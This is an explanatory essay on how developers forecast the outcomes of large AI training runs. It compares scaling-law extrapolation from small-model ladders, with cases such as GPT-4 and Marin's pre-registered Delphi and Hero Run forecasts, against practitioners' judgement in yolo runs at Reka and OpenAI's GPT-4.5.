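# Intuition and quantitative prediction in forecasting the outcomes of large AI training runs

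## What is forecast when a large model is trained

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, starts as a neural network full of random numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the network outputs, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them. A program feeds the network some text, measures how badly it predicts that text, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. One complete training of a model, from its starting weights to its final ones, is a *training run*.

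The largest training runs cost so much that developers want to know what they will get before they start. They train small models first and use the results to try to predict what the large one will be like. Some of the forecast comes from formulas that researchers fit to those results, and some comes from people who have trained many models and have a feel for what tends to work or break. Developers disagree about which deserves more trust.

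*Pretraining* is the first and usually the longest stage of a run. The model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or a piece of one, across a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then makes the model usable through further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the ones it doesn't. Most of the forecasting formulas were developed for pretraining. This limits them more than it used to because, according to the same survey, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

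### Why a large run seldom gets a second try

Developers measure the size of a run in *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, or about six operations per parameter (N) for each token of training text (D). Training a model with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly two million times as much.

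Training costs rise with compute. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that runs longer than about nine months no longer make economic sense because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. A developer can't easily repeat a six-month run if the outcome is disappointing.

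Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once, so the developer has to estimate the right settings beforehand. These settings, called *hyperparameters*, are chosen by people or by a search rather than learned by the model in training. The best-known is the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. Another is the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update. A run's *recipe* consists of its hyperparameters, architecture, mixture of training data and optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).

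One way developers test recipes on small models is by *ablation*, a small experiment that changes one part of a recipe to see its effect. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens of text. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team ran its ablations mainly on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, which by the approximation above takes about one seven-hundredth of the compute of the final run. One ablation compared two designs of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another, and found that the more economical design did as well as the standard one. The team then had to assume that this would still hold for a model three times the size, trained on more than two hundred times as much text.

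Unlike an ablation, which helps researchers choose a recipe, a *ladder* helps them estimate how well that recipe will perform at full size. It is a series of small runs of increasing size, all with the same recipe. Researchers fit a curve through the results and extend it to the full size.

This preparation is itself expensive. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. They put the share spent on final runs at about 23% for MiniMax and about 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The estimates have wide error bars, and only part of the remainder went on forecasting, since it also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Still,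 much of the work before a final run consists of finding out what will work at scale.

A forecast also has uses beyond the decision to go ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the developers compared their predictions with the actual run to increase their confidence in the training, and that having some idea of a model's abilities in advance can improve decisions about safety and deployment.

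### Four different outcomes

A forecast of how a training run will turn out can be about any of four things, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

The *final loss* is the easiest quantity to define. *Loss* measures a model's error in predicting the next token of held-out text, which it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 10% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.01 to a little over 13%. Forecasters like loss partly because it tends to be less noisy than other measures across runs of different sizes, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for choosing it for GPT-4.

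Losses on different bodies of text are not comparable, because some text is easier to predict. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, notes that good models often predict mathematics and code better than random internet writing, because a mathematical text follows a structure while a blogger picks odd words and mentions friends nobody could have guessed.

A *downstream score* is a model's result on a benchmark or task, such as an examination or a set of programming problems. It usually improves as the loss falls, but people disagree about how far it can be calculated from the loss. The same essay argues that the connection between the two weakens at larger scale. Developers who trained on general web text wanted a model that could write code and solve problems, not a good predictor of web text. At low levels of ability, models improved at both together, but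 a larger model can keep getting better at predicting forum posts and celebrity gossip for a long time before it learns much about rare and difficult mathematics.

Another set of outcomes is the *qualities users notice*, such as whether the answers are helpful, natural in tone, reliable and worth the price. OpenAI measured something of this kind by having people compare answers from GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's answers on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback, but that this training improved its factual accuracy and made it behave more as its developers wanted, changes the exam scores did not show. More generally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark results often seem to overstate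 a system's practical usefulness.

The reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model up to then, is an example of this confusion. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that interacting with the model "feels more natural". But it was 15 to 30 times as expensive to use as the company's GPT-4o, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many people were unimpressed. According to the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the launch drew attention to how little the model improved on GPT-4o, and OpenAI announced its withdrawal a month and a half later. One commentator, in a note titled *GPT 4.5*, called the episode "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Yet the model's benchmark scores were roughly what a scaling curve would have predicted, according to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a secondhand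 summary that deserves only moderate weight. Users' disappointment is good evidence about the model's usefulness and price, but rather poor evidence about whether its loss followed the predicted curve.

The remaining outcome is *whether the run finishes without serious failure*. Hugging Face complains that research reports show only what worked and leave out problems such as sudden jumps in loss and late-night debugging of the program that feeds in the data. Its own run also had a subtle bug in the way the work was split between chips. Forecasts of this outcome are poor. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave a range of forecasting methods the first fifth of real training runs, and none could reliably pick out the runs that would fail. Loss forecasts also assume a healthy run. OpenAI, for example, writes that power laws describe the loss of "properly-trained"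 models.

### The basic formula

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to completed runs, that gives the loss or another measure as a function of model size, data or compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

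E is the *irreducible loss*, the level that the loss approaches but cannot go below, however large the run. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not bring the loss to zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the penalty for limited training on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. The exponents a and b set how fast these penalties shrink. Because the terms are added together, a developer that enlarges only the model reduces only the first penalty, and the second eventually accounts for most of the loss above E.

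The constants in a scaling law are specific to the training recipe and dataset. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that scaling laws have mostly described models trained on one fixed mixture of data. They had to fit additional formulas to translate a law from one dataset to another.

Often the developer knows only its budget, and then a simpler form will do. Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed amount of compute forces a choice: a model twice the size can train on only half as much text. Somewhere between a huge model with little text and a tiny model with a great deal of it lies the split with the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, find the N that minimises L, and the best model size turns out to grow in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). With that choice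 of N, both penalties shrink at the same rate, so they merge into one term:

L(C) = E + K/C^k, where k = ab/(a+b)

In practice, researchers usually fit this form directly. As *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes, they fit the curve to the best loss at each level of compute, which takes less experimental work than the five-constant version because that version requires near-optimal losses for many combinations of N and D. OpenAI used the one-variable form for GPT-4. However, this form applies only to runs whose compute is divided in about the same way as in the fitted runs. A developer that trains a small model for a very long time, to make it cheap to run afterwards, needs the version with N and D.

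An example with invented numbers shows how an extrapolation works. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7, and a developer has trained two small models with the same recipe. The model trained with 10^20 FLOP reached a loss of 2.30, and the one trained with 10^21 FLOP reached 2.18.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Excess over 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.30 (measured) | 0.60 |
| 10^21 | 2.18 (measured) | 0.48 |
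| 10^22 | 2.08 (forecast) | 0.38 |
| 10^23 | 2.01 (forecast) | 0.31 |

The part of the loss above 1.7 fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a factor of 0.8. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies this part by 0.8 again, so k is about 0.097. Two more tenfold increases give 0.48 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31, and adding back the 1.7 gives a forecast loss of about 2.01 at 10^23 FLOP. The *extrapolation factor*, the compute of the run being forecast divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is 100 here.

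The gains are small and shrink as compute grows. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.17, from 2.18 to 2.01, and the table does not show whether the model with the lower loss can do anything the other could not.

### Where judgement comes in

*Judgement* here means a forecast or decision based on experience and a qualitative reading of the situation rather than a fitted formula. Many people would call it intuition. Zhao and colleagues give an everyday example: a researcher reads a run's configuration and code, watches the first stretch of its loss curve, and stops the run if it shows no promise. Much of this knowledge is never written down. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, an essay by a practitioner, opens with a warning that much of it is "vibes" and an attempt to express tacit knowledge.

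Forecasting with a formula also takes judgement, because someone has to choose the formula, which runs to fit it to and how to train them. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed 51 scaling papers and found differences at every step, from the equation itself, which may reflect a researcher's intuition, to how parameters were counted and the curve fitted. The number of data points behind each law ranged from 4 to several hundred in the papers that reported it, and only 28 of the 51 described how they had fitted the curve. Measuring compute also involves a choice. Epoch AI notes that a large model may have been used to generate part of the training text for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the larger one's training.

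The invented example contains a choice of this kind. Two measurements can't determine three constants, so the forecaster had to assume the irreducible loss of 1.7. If the forecaster had assumed 1.9, the same two losses would have given 2.04 at 10^23 FLOP. A formula with no irreducible loss would have given 1.96. These answers differ by 0.08, which is as much as the loss falls between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP in the table. More runs would reduce the difference, and a serious ladder has more than two, but the problem would not go away entirely. Researchers still argue over the constants in the original law, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens.

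People disagree about how much judgment is still needed once a scaling curve has been fitted. Some think a developer that keeps its recipe consistent and carefully builds a ladder of smaller models can calculate the most important results before starting the large run. Others think the success of a large run depends mostly on factors the curve doesn't capture, and that people who have trained such models before can judge those factors best.

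## The view that the outcome can be calculated in advance

Developers who trust calculation argue that, with one recipe and a careful ladder of smaller runs, they can predict the final loss of a run hundreds of times larger before it starts, with an error of a fraction of a per cent. Percy Liang (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford University, describes the ambition in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*: "we want to know it'll be good before we even start training". Marin is a project that trains language models in public view.

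This view is based on the repeated finding that when researchers keep the recipe fixed and increase compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The curve has so few constants that a modest number of small runs is enough to estimate them. A developer that trusts the curve can compare two recipes by how they improve with compute, instead of by one small test of each, and can work out how large a model to train with its compute budget. It can also check the real run against the forecast. If the loss is well above the forecast, there is probably a mistake in the code, the data or the settings.

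*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a public platform for testing new model designs, describes forecasting from small runs as a widely adopted industry practice. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) goes further and treats all of model development as an optimisation problem. It attributes progress to a process that can keep improving successive models and that includes a scaling-based framework for pretraining decisions. If that is right, a developer depends less on anyone's talent for spotting a good recipe.

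### How a ladder produces a forecast

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the models in a fit typically have to belong to one family, with the same architecture and the same kind of training text, and differ only in their number of parameters and amount of training. Otherwise the forecaster can't tell whether a lower loss came from the extra compute or from a change in the architecture or text.

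A single recipe can use different settings at different sizes. In the ladders of Wang and colleagues, the best learning rate fell as models grew and as they trained on more text. A recipe therefore has to include rules for adjusting such settings with size, and the small runs have to follow the same rules as the large one.

The developer then picks several compute budgets, all well below that of the planned run. Wang and colleagues use five, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. At each budget they train four to six models of different sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* is a typical model from such a sweep. It has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens, which used 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The same budget could have trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on about 35 billion tokens.

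On a graph of loss against model size, the runs at one compute budget form a shallow U-shaped curve. Loss is higher at one end because the models are too small, and at the other because they were trained on too little text. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget, and the developer can find it as long as it tried both smaller and larger sizes.

For an unfamiliar design, the search also has to cover the learning rate and batch size. Wang and colleagues give the example of a grid with four values of each, which requires sixteen runs for every model size at every budget. Most of these runs are tiny, and the largest budget accounts for most of the total compute.

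Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops as they do. Wang and colleagues found that runs with low learning rates can have a lower loss for most of training and then fall behind during this final phase, so developers who compare losses halfway through may choose the wrong settings.

The forecaster keeps the lowest loss for each model size at each budget and fits the scaling law to those points. The fitted law gives the best model size for the large budget, the amount of text to train it on, and the expected loss. The forecaster then fixes the constants and publishes the forecast with a date before training the large model by the same recipe and comparing the result with the forecast.

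Wang and colleagues tested their own laws in roughly this way, but did not announce the forecasts beforehand. They built ladders for two designs based on the open models Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, fixed the constants, and then trained four models with up to about ten times the compute of the largest ladder run.

| Design | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
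| Qwen3.5 | 1.79 billion | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.634 | 2.629 | +0.18% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.64 billion | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2.550 | 2.542 | +0.31% |
| OLMo3 | 1.91 billion | 3.0 × 10^20 | 2.605 | 2.613 | −0.30% |
| OLMo3 | 3.36 billion | 9.8 × 10^20 | 2.477 | 2.489 | −0.49% |

The average error in the predicted loss was 0.32%, only slightly above the laws' errors of 0.25% and 0.27% on the runs used to fit them. Their predictions of the best learning rate were much less accurate, differing from the best measured values by an average of 35% for one design and 23% for the other. Near the best learning rate, such differences barely change the loss, so a forecaster can misjudge the learning rate by a third and still get the loss nearly right.

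This tolerance can also hide mistakes. Wang and colleagues later trained a Qwen3.5 model with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, or about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 in the longest ladder run at that size. They tried eleven combinations of learning rate and batch size. The law overestimated the loss for all eleven, by about 1% on average, which is still a decent forecast of the general level. But the combination with the lowest forecast loss had the highest measured loss. All the measured losses were within 1% of the lowest, so the law was no help in choosing among them. The search that found good settings, across this stage and a shorter one that followed, used about eleven times as much compute as a single run with the finished recipe.

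### The record up to GPT-4

The idea predates today's chatbots: Joel Hestness and colleagues described scaling laws for neural networks in 2017. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues established power laws relating a language model's loss to its size, data and compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues added a method for choosing the model's size, which was to compare models of different sizes trained with the same compute budget.

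Correctly forecasting a future run is stronger evidence for this view than fitting a curve to past runs. The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI fitted the one-variable law to smaller models trained by the same method, and reported that the curve had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of coding problems. This success carried more weight than one with a small experimental model would have, because GPT-4 was a frontier commercial model at the time. But OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together after training had finished, so outsiders have to trust the company that the forecast came first. They also can't inspect the training recipe or refit the curve.

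In 2024, researchers trained 104 models, ranging from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets. They forecast the loss of two runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One of the runs was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, which is close to the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for that compute budget.

The other was a smaller model, of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, or more than 600 tokens per parameter, about 32 times the usual ratio. Developers often overtrain small models to make them cheap to run, so a forecasting method that worked only at the ideal ratio would fail for many of the models people use. The researchers designed their law to extrapolate to more overtraining as well as to larger models. Wang and colleagues had no runs this long in their ladder, which may explain part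 of their 1% error.

### Marin's Delphi forecast

Marin's Delphi project, from 2026, is a much more open test. Marin describes it as a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete set of training choices, a suite of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. The largest run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. Before it began, the team published a forecast of its final loss that proved accurate to within 0.2%.

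Li and Liu (2026) reanalysed the suite in *Meta Models* and counted 81 runs in its lower part, with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The extrapolation factor was therefore about 333. Most of the runs were much smaller than the largest of those budgets, but even if all 81 had been that size, together they would have used less than a quarter of the compute of the run they were meant to predict.

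An error expressed as a percentage of the loss can make a forecast look better than it is, because the loss changes so slowly with compute. Converting the error into compute makes its size easier to judge. In the invented example from the previous section, where the loss at 10^23 FLOP was 2.01, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 14%, and an error of 1% to misjudging it by a factor of nearly two. Real curves have other constants, but by this comparison 0.2% is very good and 1% is much less impressive than it sounds.

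The 0.2% error on the largest run may also be somewhat lucky. Delphi included six more runs above the ladder, three at 10^21 FLOP and three at 10^22. Li and Liu report that the team's own forecast missed by an average of 0.0182 over all seven. On a loss between 2 and 3, an error of 0.2% is at most 0.006. If both figures describe the same forecast, it was more accurate than usual on the largest run, and its average error was between about 0.6% and 0.9%.

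Forecasts like this depend on a recipe that behaves the same way at every size, and Marin's earlier work shows that not every recipe does. According to its report on a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin began by scaling up its existing recipe, but the loss spiked far more often than it had in the project's 8-billion-parameter model. Some outside observers told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Because the team changed the recipe partway through, the run doesn't lie on any single curve, and a ladder built with the original recipe could have forecast its final loss only by luck.

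Delphi's recipe has fewer hyperparameters that developers must set correctly at every scale. Marin used AdamH, an optimizer that holds the overall magnitude of each of the model's main weight matrices at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step, and so the need to choose its strength.

A formula sets the learning rate, so nobody had to decide at the time how cautious to be with an unusually long run. Among other adjustments, the formula multiplies the rate by (T0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T0 is a reference value of 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor is about 0.19, which by itself reduces the rate to roughly a fifth of what it would be for a run of the reference length.

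Finding such settings takes many experiments. Li and Liu describe a Delphi sweep of 3,737 runs, which varied seven optimizer settings across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. The accuracy of the forecast also depended on how the data were fitted. When Li and Liu fitted the standard formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the 81 smaller runs, its predictions for the seven larger runs were off by 0.149 on average, about eight times the error of the Marin team's forecast. Marin also used the suite to forecast some benchmark scores, which requires a further step after predicting the loss.

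### Two forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin next tried a different type of model, a *mixture-of-experts*, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model can have a great many parameters while using about as much computation per token as a much smaller one. In the spring of 2026 the team launched a run with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token, again on a budget of 10^23 FLOP. Liang reported that the team pre-registered a predicted loss of 2.252.

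According to a one-line summary on Backlist, an aggregator that carries Liang's post, Marin beat this figure, so the final loss was presumably lower than 2.252. The summary is secondhand and doesn't give the final loss, so it is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. A final loss of 2.25 would strongly support the method, but a loss of 2.15 would mean the forecast was poor, even though the model was better than predicted.

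The project's later and larger effort, the Marin Hero Run, trains a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marin's official law for this run had the form L = 1.5 + A/C^α, where α corresponds to k in the earlier formula. The team set the irreducible loss at 1.5 and estimated A and α from four smaller runs. It repeated the fit for each stage of training, so the law gives an expected loss during the run as well as at the end.

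On 25 August 2026, while the run was under way, Li and Liu archived a copy of that law together with a forecast of their own. They made the forecast with TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting numbers in tables. They gave it the records of the four ladder runs and the first five evaluations of the Hero Run, which covered the first 3.84% of its training.

Over the following month there were fourteen more evaluations, the last at 14.61% of training. The official law was off by 0.0576 on average, and Li and Liu's forecast by 0.0216. The loss at the last evaluation was about 2.25, so the official law's average error was about 2.6% of that loss. On the invented curve, an error of this size would be like misjudging the compute by a factor of five.

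This is a much worse result than Delphi's, but it doesn't show that Li and Liu had a better way to forecast a run before it starts. When they gave TabPFN only the four ladder runs, its error was 0.0788, larger than the official law's. TabPFN's advantage came entirely from seeing the first few per cent of training, which evidently carried information about the Hero Run that the four smaller runs did not.

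Li and Liu found a similar but less consistent result in the Delphi data. Giving TabPFN the first 20% of each of the seven larger runs cut its average error on the rest by 56%, but the forecasts improved for only four of the seven. Such information can help a developer decide whether to stop or adjust a run, but it comes after the developer has chosen the model's size and recipe and started paying for the run.

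Li and Liu also gave a range of likely values with each forecast, which the official law did not. All fourteen outcomes fell inside their 90% ranges, but the ranges were wide. The one for the final loss ran from 1.850 to 2.455, and the loss had already dropped well below the upper end with 85% of the training still to go. Neither forecast has been checked against a final loss, which is the main test, because the run crashed before reaching one.

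### Why the date of a forecast matters

*Pre-registration* means publishing a prediction, or at least recording it with a reliable time stamp, before anyone knows the result. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's hypotheses in advance. Forecasts from scaling laws need pre-registration because researchers can nearly always adjust a curve's constants to make it pass through a result they already know.

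In the previous section's invented example, the forecast depended on an assumed irreducible loss. For any loss at 10^23 FLOP from 1.96 to just under 2.18, some choice of irreducible loss puts it and the two measured losses exactly on one curve. Someone who fits the curve after the run can therefore report a perfect match for any result in that range, so the match is not evidence that the method can forecast. Adding more runs to the ladder reduces this freedom but doesn't eliminate it.

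The usual safeguard is to leave the large runs out of the fit and then check the curve against them. This helps less when the losses of the large runs are already known, as they were in Li and Liu's reanalysis of Delphi. They fitted TabPFN to only the 81 smaller runs, and its predictions for the seven larger ones were off by 0.0093 on average, about half the error of Marin's own forecast. But in that version TabPFN predicted how far each run would depart from a fitted scaling law. When it predicted the loss directly, the error was 0.053. A researcher who can see the answers may choose the better version in good faith, while Marin had to commit to its forecast without seeing them. TabPFN also did worse than Marin on the largest run, where its error was 0.032, several times Marin's.

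A time stamp also helps keep failed forecasts on the record. A developer that keeps its forecasts private until the results are in can publish the successes and drop the rest. Marin's public logs prevented this for the Hero Run. Anyone could see the official law's predictions diverge from the measured losses, and two outside researchers published the errors.

Li and Liu recorded their Hero Run forecast in a version-controlled archive about five hours before the next evaluation arrived. This is good evidence of the date, but it is weaker than registering the forecast with an independent registry. They also acknowledge that they settled the scoring rules only after the first two results were in. The gap between 0.0216 and 0.0576 is too wide for the choice of rules to explain much of it, but that choice could decide a closer contest.

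### The forecasts nobody outside can check

The most commercially important forecasts are missing from this record. Delphi's largest run used 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much. Companies that train models of that size have strong reasons to forecast their runs and probably have long histories of small runs to draw on, but they seldom publish a prediction before the result. People usually cite OpenAI's account of GPT-4 as the exception, but OpenAI published it only after the forecast had succeeded.

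This gap could hide evidence in either direction. Closed laboratories may forecast better than Marin because they can afford larger ladders and refine one recipe over several generations of models. They may also have missed badly on runs that no one outside has heard of. Accurate forecasts make a company look competent, so companies have more reason to publish them than poor ones, and the published examples are likely to be better than average.

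The pre-registered forecasts described here come largely from a single project. One came within 0.2%. For another, neither Liang's post nor Backlist's summary gives a final loss to compare with the forecast. The Hero Run forecast was off by an average of 2.6% of the latest loss before the run stopped. Delphi shows that a careful team can calculate the loss of a large run in advance, at least for a conventional model and a recipe designed for the purpose. Three forecasts are too few to say how often such a team will succeed, particularly when it changes the type of model.

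## The view that experienced judgement decides

A ladder forecasts the result of a recipe that someone has already chosen. Marin's best forecast came within 0.2%, but it didn't show whether an untried architecture or mixture of text would have given a better model for the same money. People who put judgement first think the choice of recipe accounts for much of the difference between strong and mediocre models. They also think there are far too many possible recipes to test, so someone has to guess, and some people guess much better than others. A developer also needs those people during the run, when a strange reading may mean nothing or may mean weeks of wasted computing, and at the end, when it has to decide how good the model is.

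### Two ways to settle a recipe

Yi Tay helped lead the modelling work on PaLM 2, one of Google's large language models, and left in 2023 to co-found the startup Reka. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* describes how a large company chooses a training recipe. It tries its ideas on models of about 1 billion parameters, keeps the best ones, and tests those again at 8 billion, 64 billion and 300 billion. These runs are used to pick the recipe, unlike the runs in a ladder.

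Testing at larger sizes quickly gets expensive. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, each eightfold increase in size takes 64 times as much compute, so a single test at 64 billion parameters uses as much as about 4,100 tests at 1 billion. A rich developer can still afford to test several candidates at the middle sizes, but a startup usually can't.

A *yolo run* (from "you only live once") changes many things at once without testing each at small scale. Jason Wei, who worked at OpenAI, described the practice in remarks reprinted in Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. Wei writes that researchers are traditionally advised to change one thing at a time, and that he follows this advice quite strictly because it shows what each component does. But this approach is slow, especially for finding out how components affect one another. Testing ten yes-or-no choices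 separately takes ten ablations, while testing every combination takes 1,024 runs.

In a yolo run, the researcher sets the hyperparameters, decides which parts of the model matter and anticipates problems mostly by intuition. Wei points out that this is unlikely to work because one bad hyperparameter can ruin the run. To illustrate the odds, suppose a recipe contains ten choices, all of which must be right, and the researcher has the same chance of getting each one right.

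| Chance of getting each choice right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Someone who is right 95% of the time on each choice succeeds more than five times as often as someone who is right 80% of the time. This would explain why Wei rates people who can choose that well at 10 to 100 times an ordinary researcher and wants them to have as many chips as they ask for. Real recipes leave more room for error than the table suggests, though. In the ladders of Wang and colleagues, for example, the guess at the learning rate only needed to be roughly right.

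### How Reka trained its models

Reka had little choice but to guess. It had about 20 employees, of whom three to five worked on pretraining, and about $60 million in funding. Most of the chips it had arranged to rent arrived only in December 2023, and for a long time before that the team had only about 500 chips of an older type. It released Reka Flash, with 21 billion parameters, in February 2024 and its largest model, Reka Core, in April.

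Reka's team couldn't even be sure how much compute it had, because much of the hardware it rented was faulty when it arrived, and one faulty machine can stop a whole training job. Before he left Google, Tay had expected to work out how many FLOP a number of chips would provide, and what model those FLOP would produce. The failures made those calculations unreliable. Any scaling law takes compute as an input, so a developer that doesn't know how much it will get can't rely much on the output.

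According to Tay, Reka's team reached its recipe after very few ablations, on smaller models and shorter runs, and otherwise relied on "gut feeling and instinct". The team did test designs on models of about 4 billion parameters, and Tay took a wildly unstable loss at that size as a sure sign of a bad model. The results were good for such a small company. Latent Space reports that Reka Core entered a public leaderboard in seventh place, among models from companies with hundreds of researchers.

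### What the skill consists of

Tay attributes the result to what he calls a strong prior. He and several colleagues had trained large models in earlier jobs, and that experience let them rule out most recipes without testing them.

Tay's views on architecture are a good example. In the interview he recommends the transformer, the standard design for language models, with a handful of modifications that he associates with Noam Shazeer, a former colleague at Google. One of them, SwiGLU, is a small change inside the network's layers that is easy to program and reliably helps. Another, grouped-query attention, makes a model faster to use. An earlier method with the same purpose often made the model somewhat worse, so teams had to argue each time about whether the speed was worth it. Grouped-query attention removed that drawback, which in Tay's view settled the argument. Theory had little to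 do with these modifications, and Tay recalls that Shazeer's own paper credited the success of SwiGLU to "divine benevolence".

Wei's best guess is that the people who make yolo runs work have built up intuition over decades of experiments and deeply understand what makes a language model successful, but he admits that he doesn't know how they do it. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he says a colleague might make yolo runs work better than he did because the colleague had built the codebase. Someone who wrote the program presumably knows which settings are delicate and what tends to break.

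In a separate essay, *Dopamine cycles in AI research*, Wei describes how such intuition develops. A researcher guesses what an experiment will show, spends the compute to run it and sees the result. Small experiments provide this feedback quickly and repeatedly, whereas a large, risky project may take a long time to succeed or fail. This weakens the case for judgement, because most of a researcher's practice comes from small runs. Using that intuition to decide about a very large run means extrapolating, just as using a fitted curve does.

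*Research taste* is a broader ability, a sense of which problems deserve attention and which results matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote shortly after the release of GPT-3 that the best researchers spend the most time asking what the important problems in their field are, and so have the best "problem taste". He described it as combining independent thinking, reasoning about the future and finding ways to attack a problem. Tay says he learned some of his taste from Quoc Le, his manager at Google, over many conversations and without any explicit rules. Research taste affects what sort of model a developer decides to train, though it can't be used to pick the right learning rate.

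When an interviewer asked Tay whether he could have said before training that Reka would beat GPT-3.5, he answered that "nobody can predict the future". He was confident that the models would be good, but mainly because he trusted the team to improve them in a few steps. If the first human evaluation gave a disappointing number, he expected five more attempts to bring it up to the target. He compared this to the confidence of someone good at puzzles, who can expect to solve a new one within the hour without knowing the answer yet.

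### GPT-4.5: a predictable loss and a mysterious result

OpenAI had far more people and compute than Reka, so GPT-4.5 is a better guide to how much judgement is still needed when a developer can test extensively. OpenAI began work on the model about two years before the team discussed it in public, knowing that a large new computer cluster was coming. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of that discussion, describes about a year of preparation before training started, including trial runs and studies of whether each improvement persisted as models grew. Hundreds of people took part.

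In the discussion, which OpenAI published in April 2025, Altman questioned three members of the team. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) identifies them as Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on getting models to learn more from less data. The written versions come from automatic transcripts and summaries, so they are more reliable on what happened than on the exact words.

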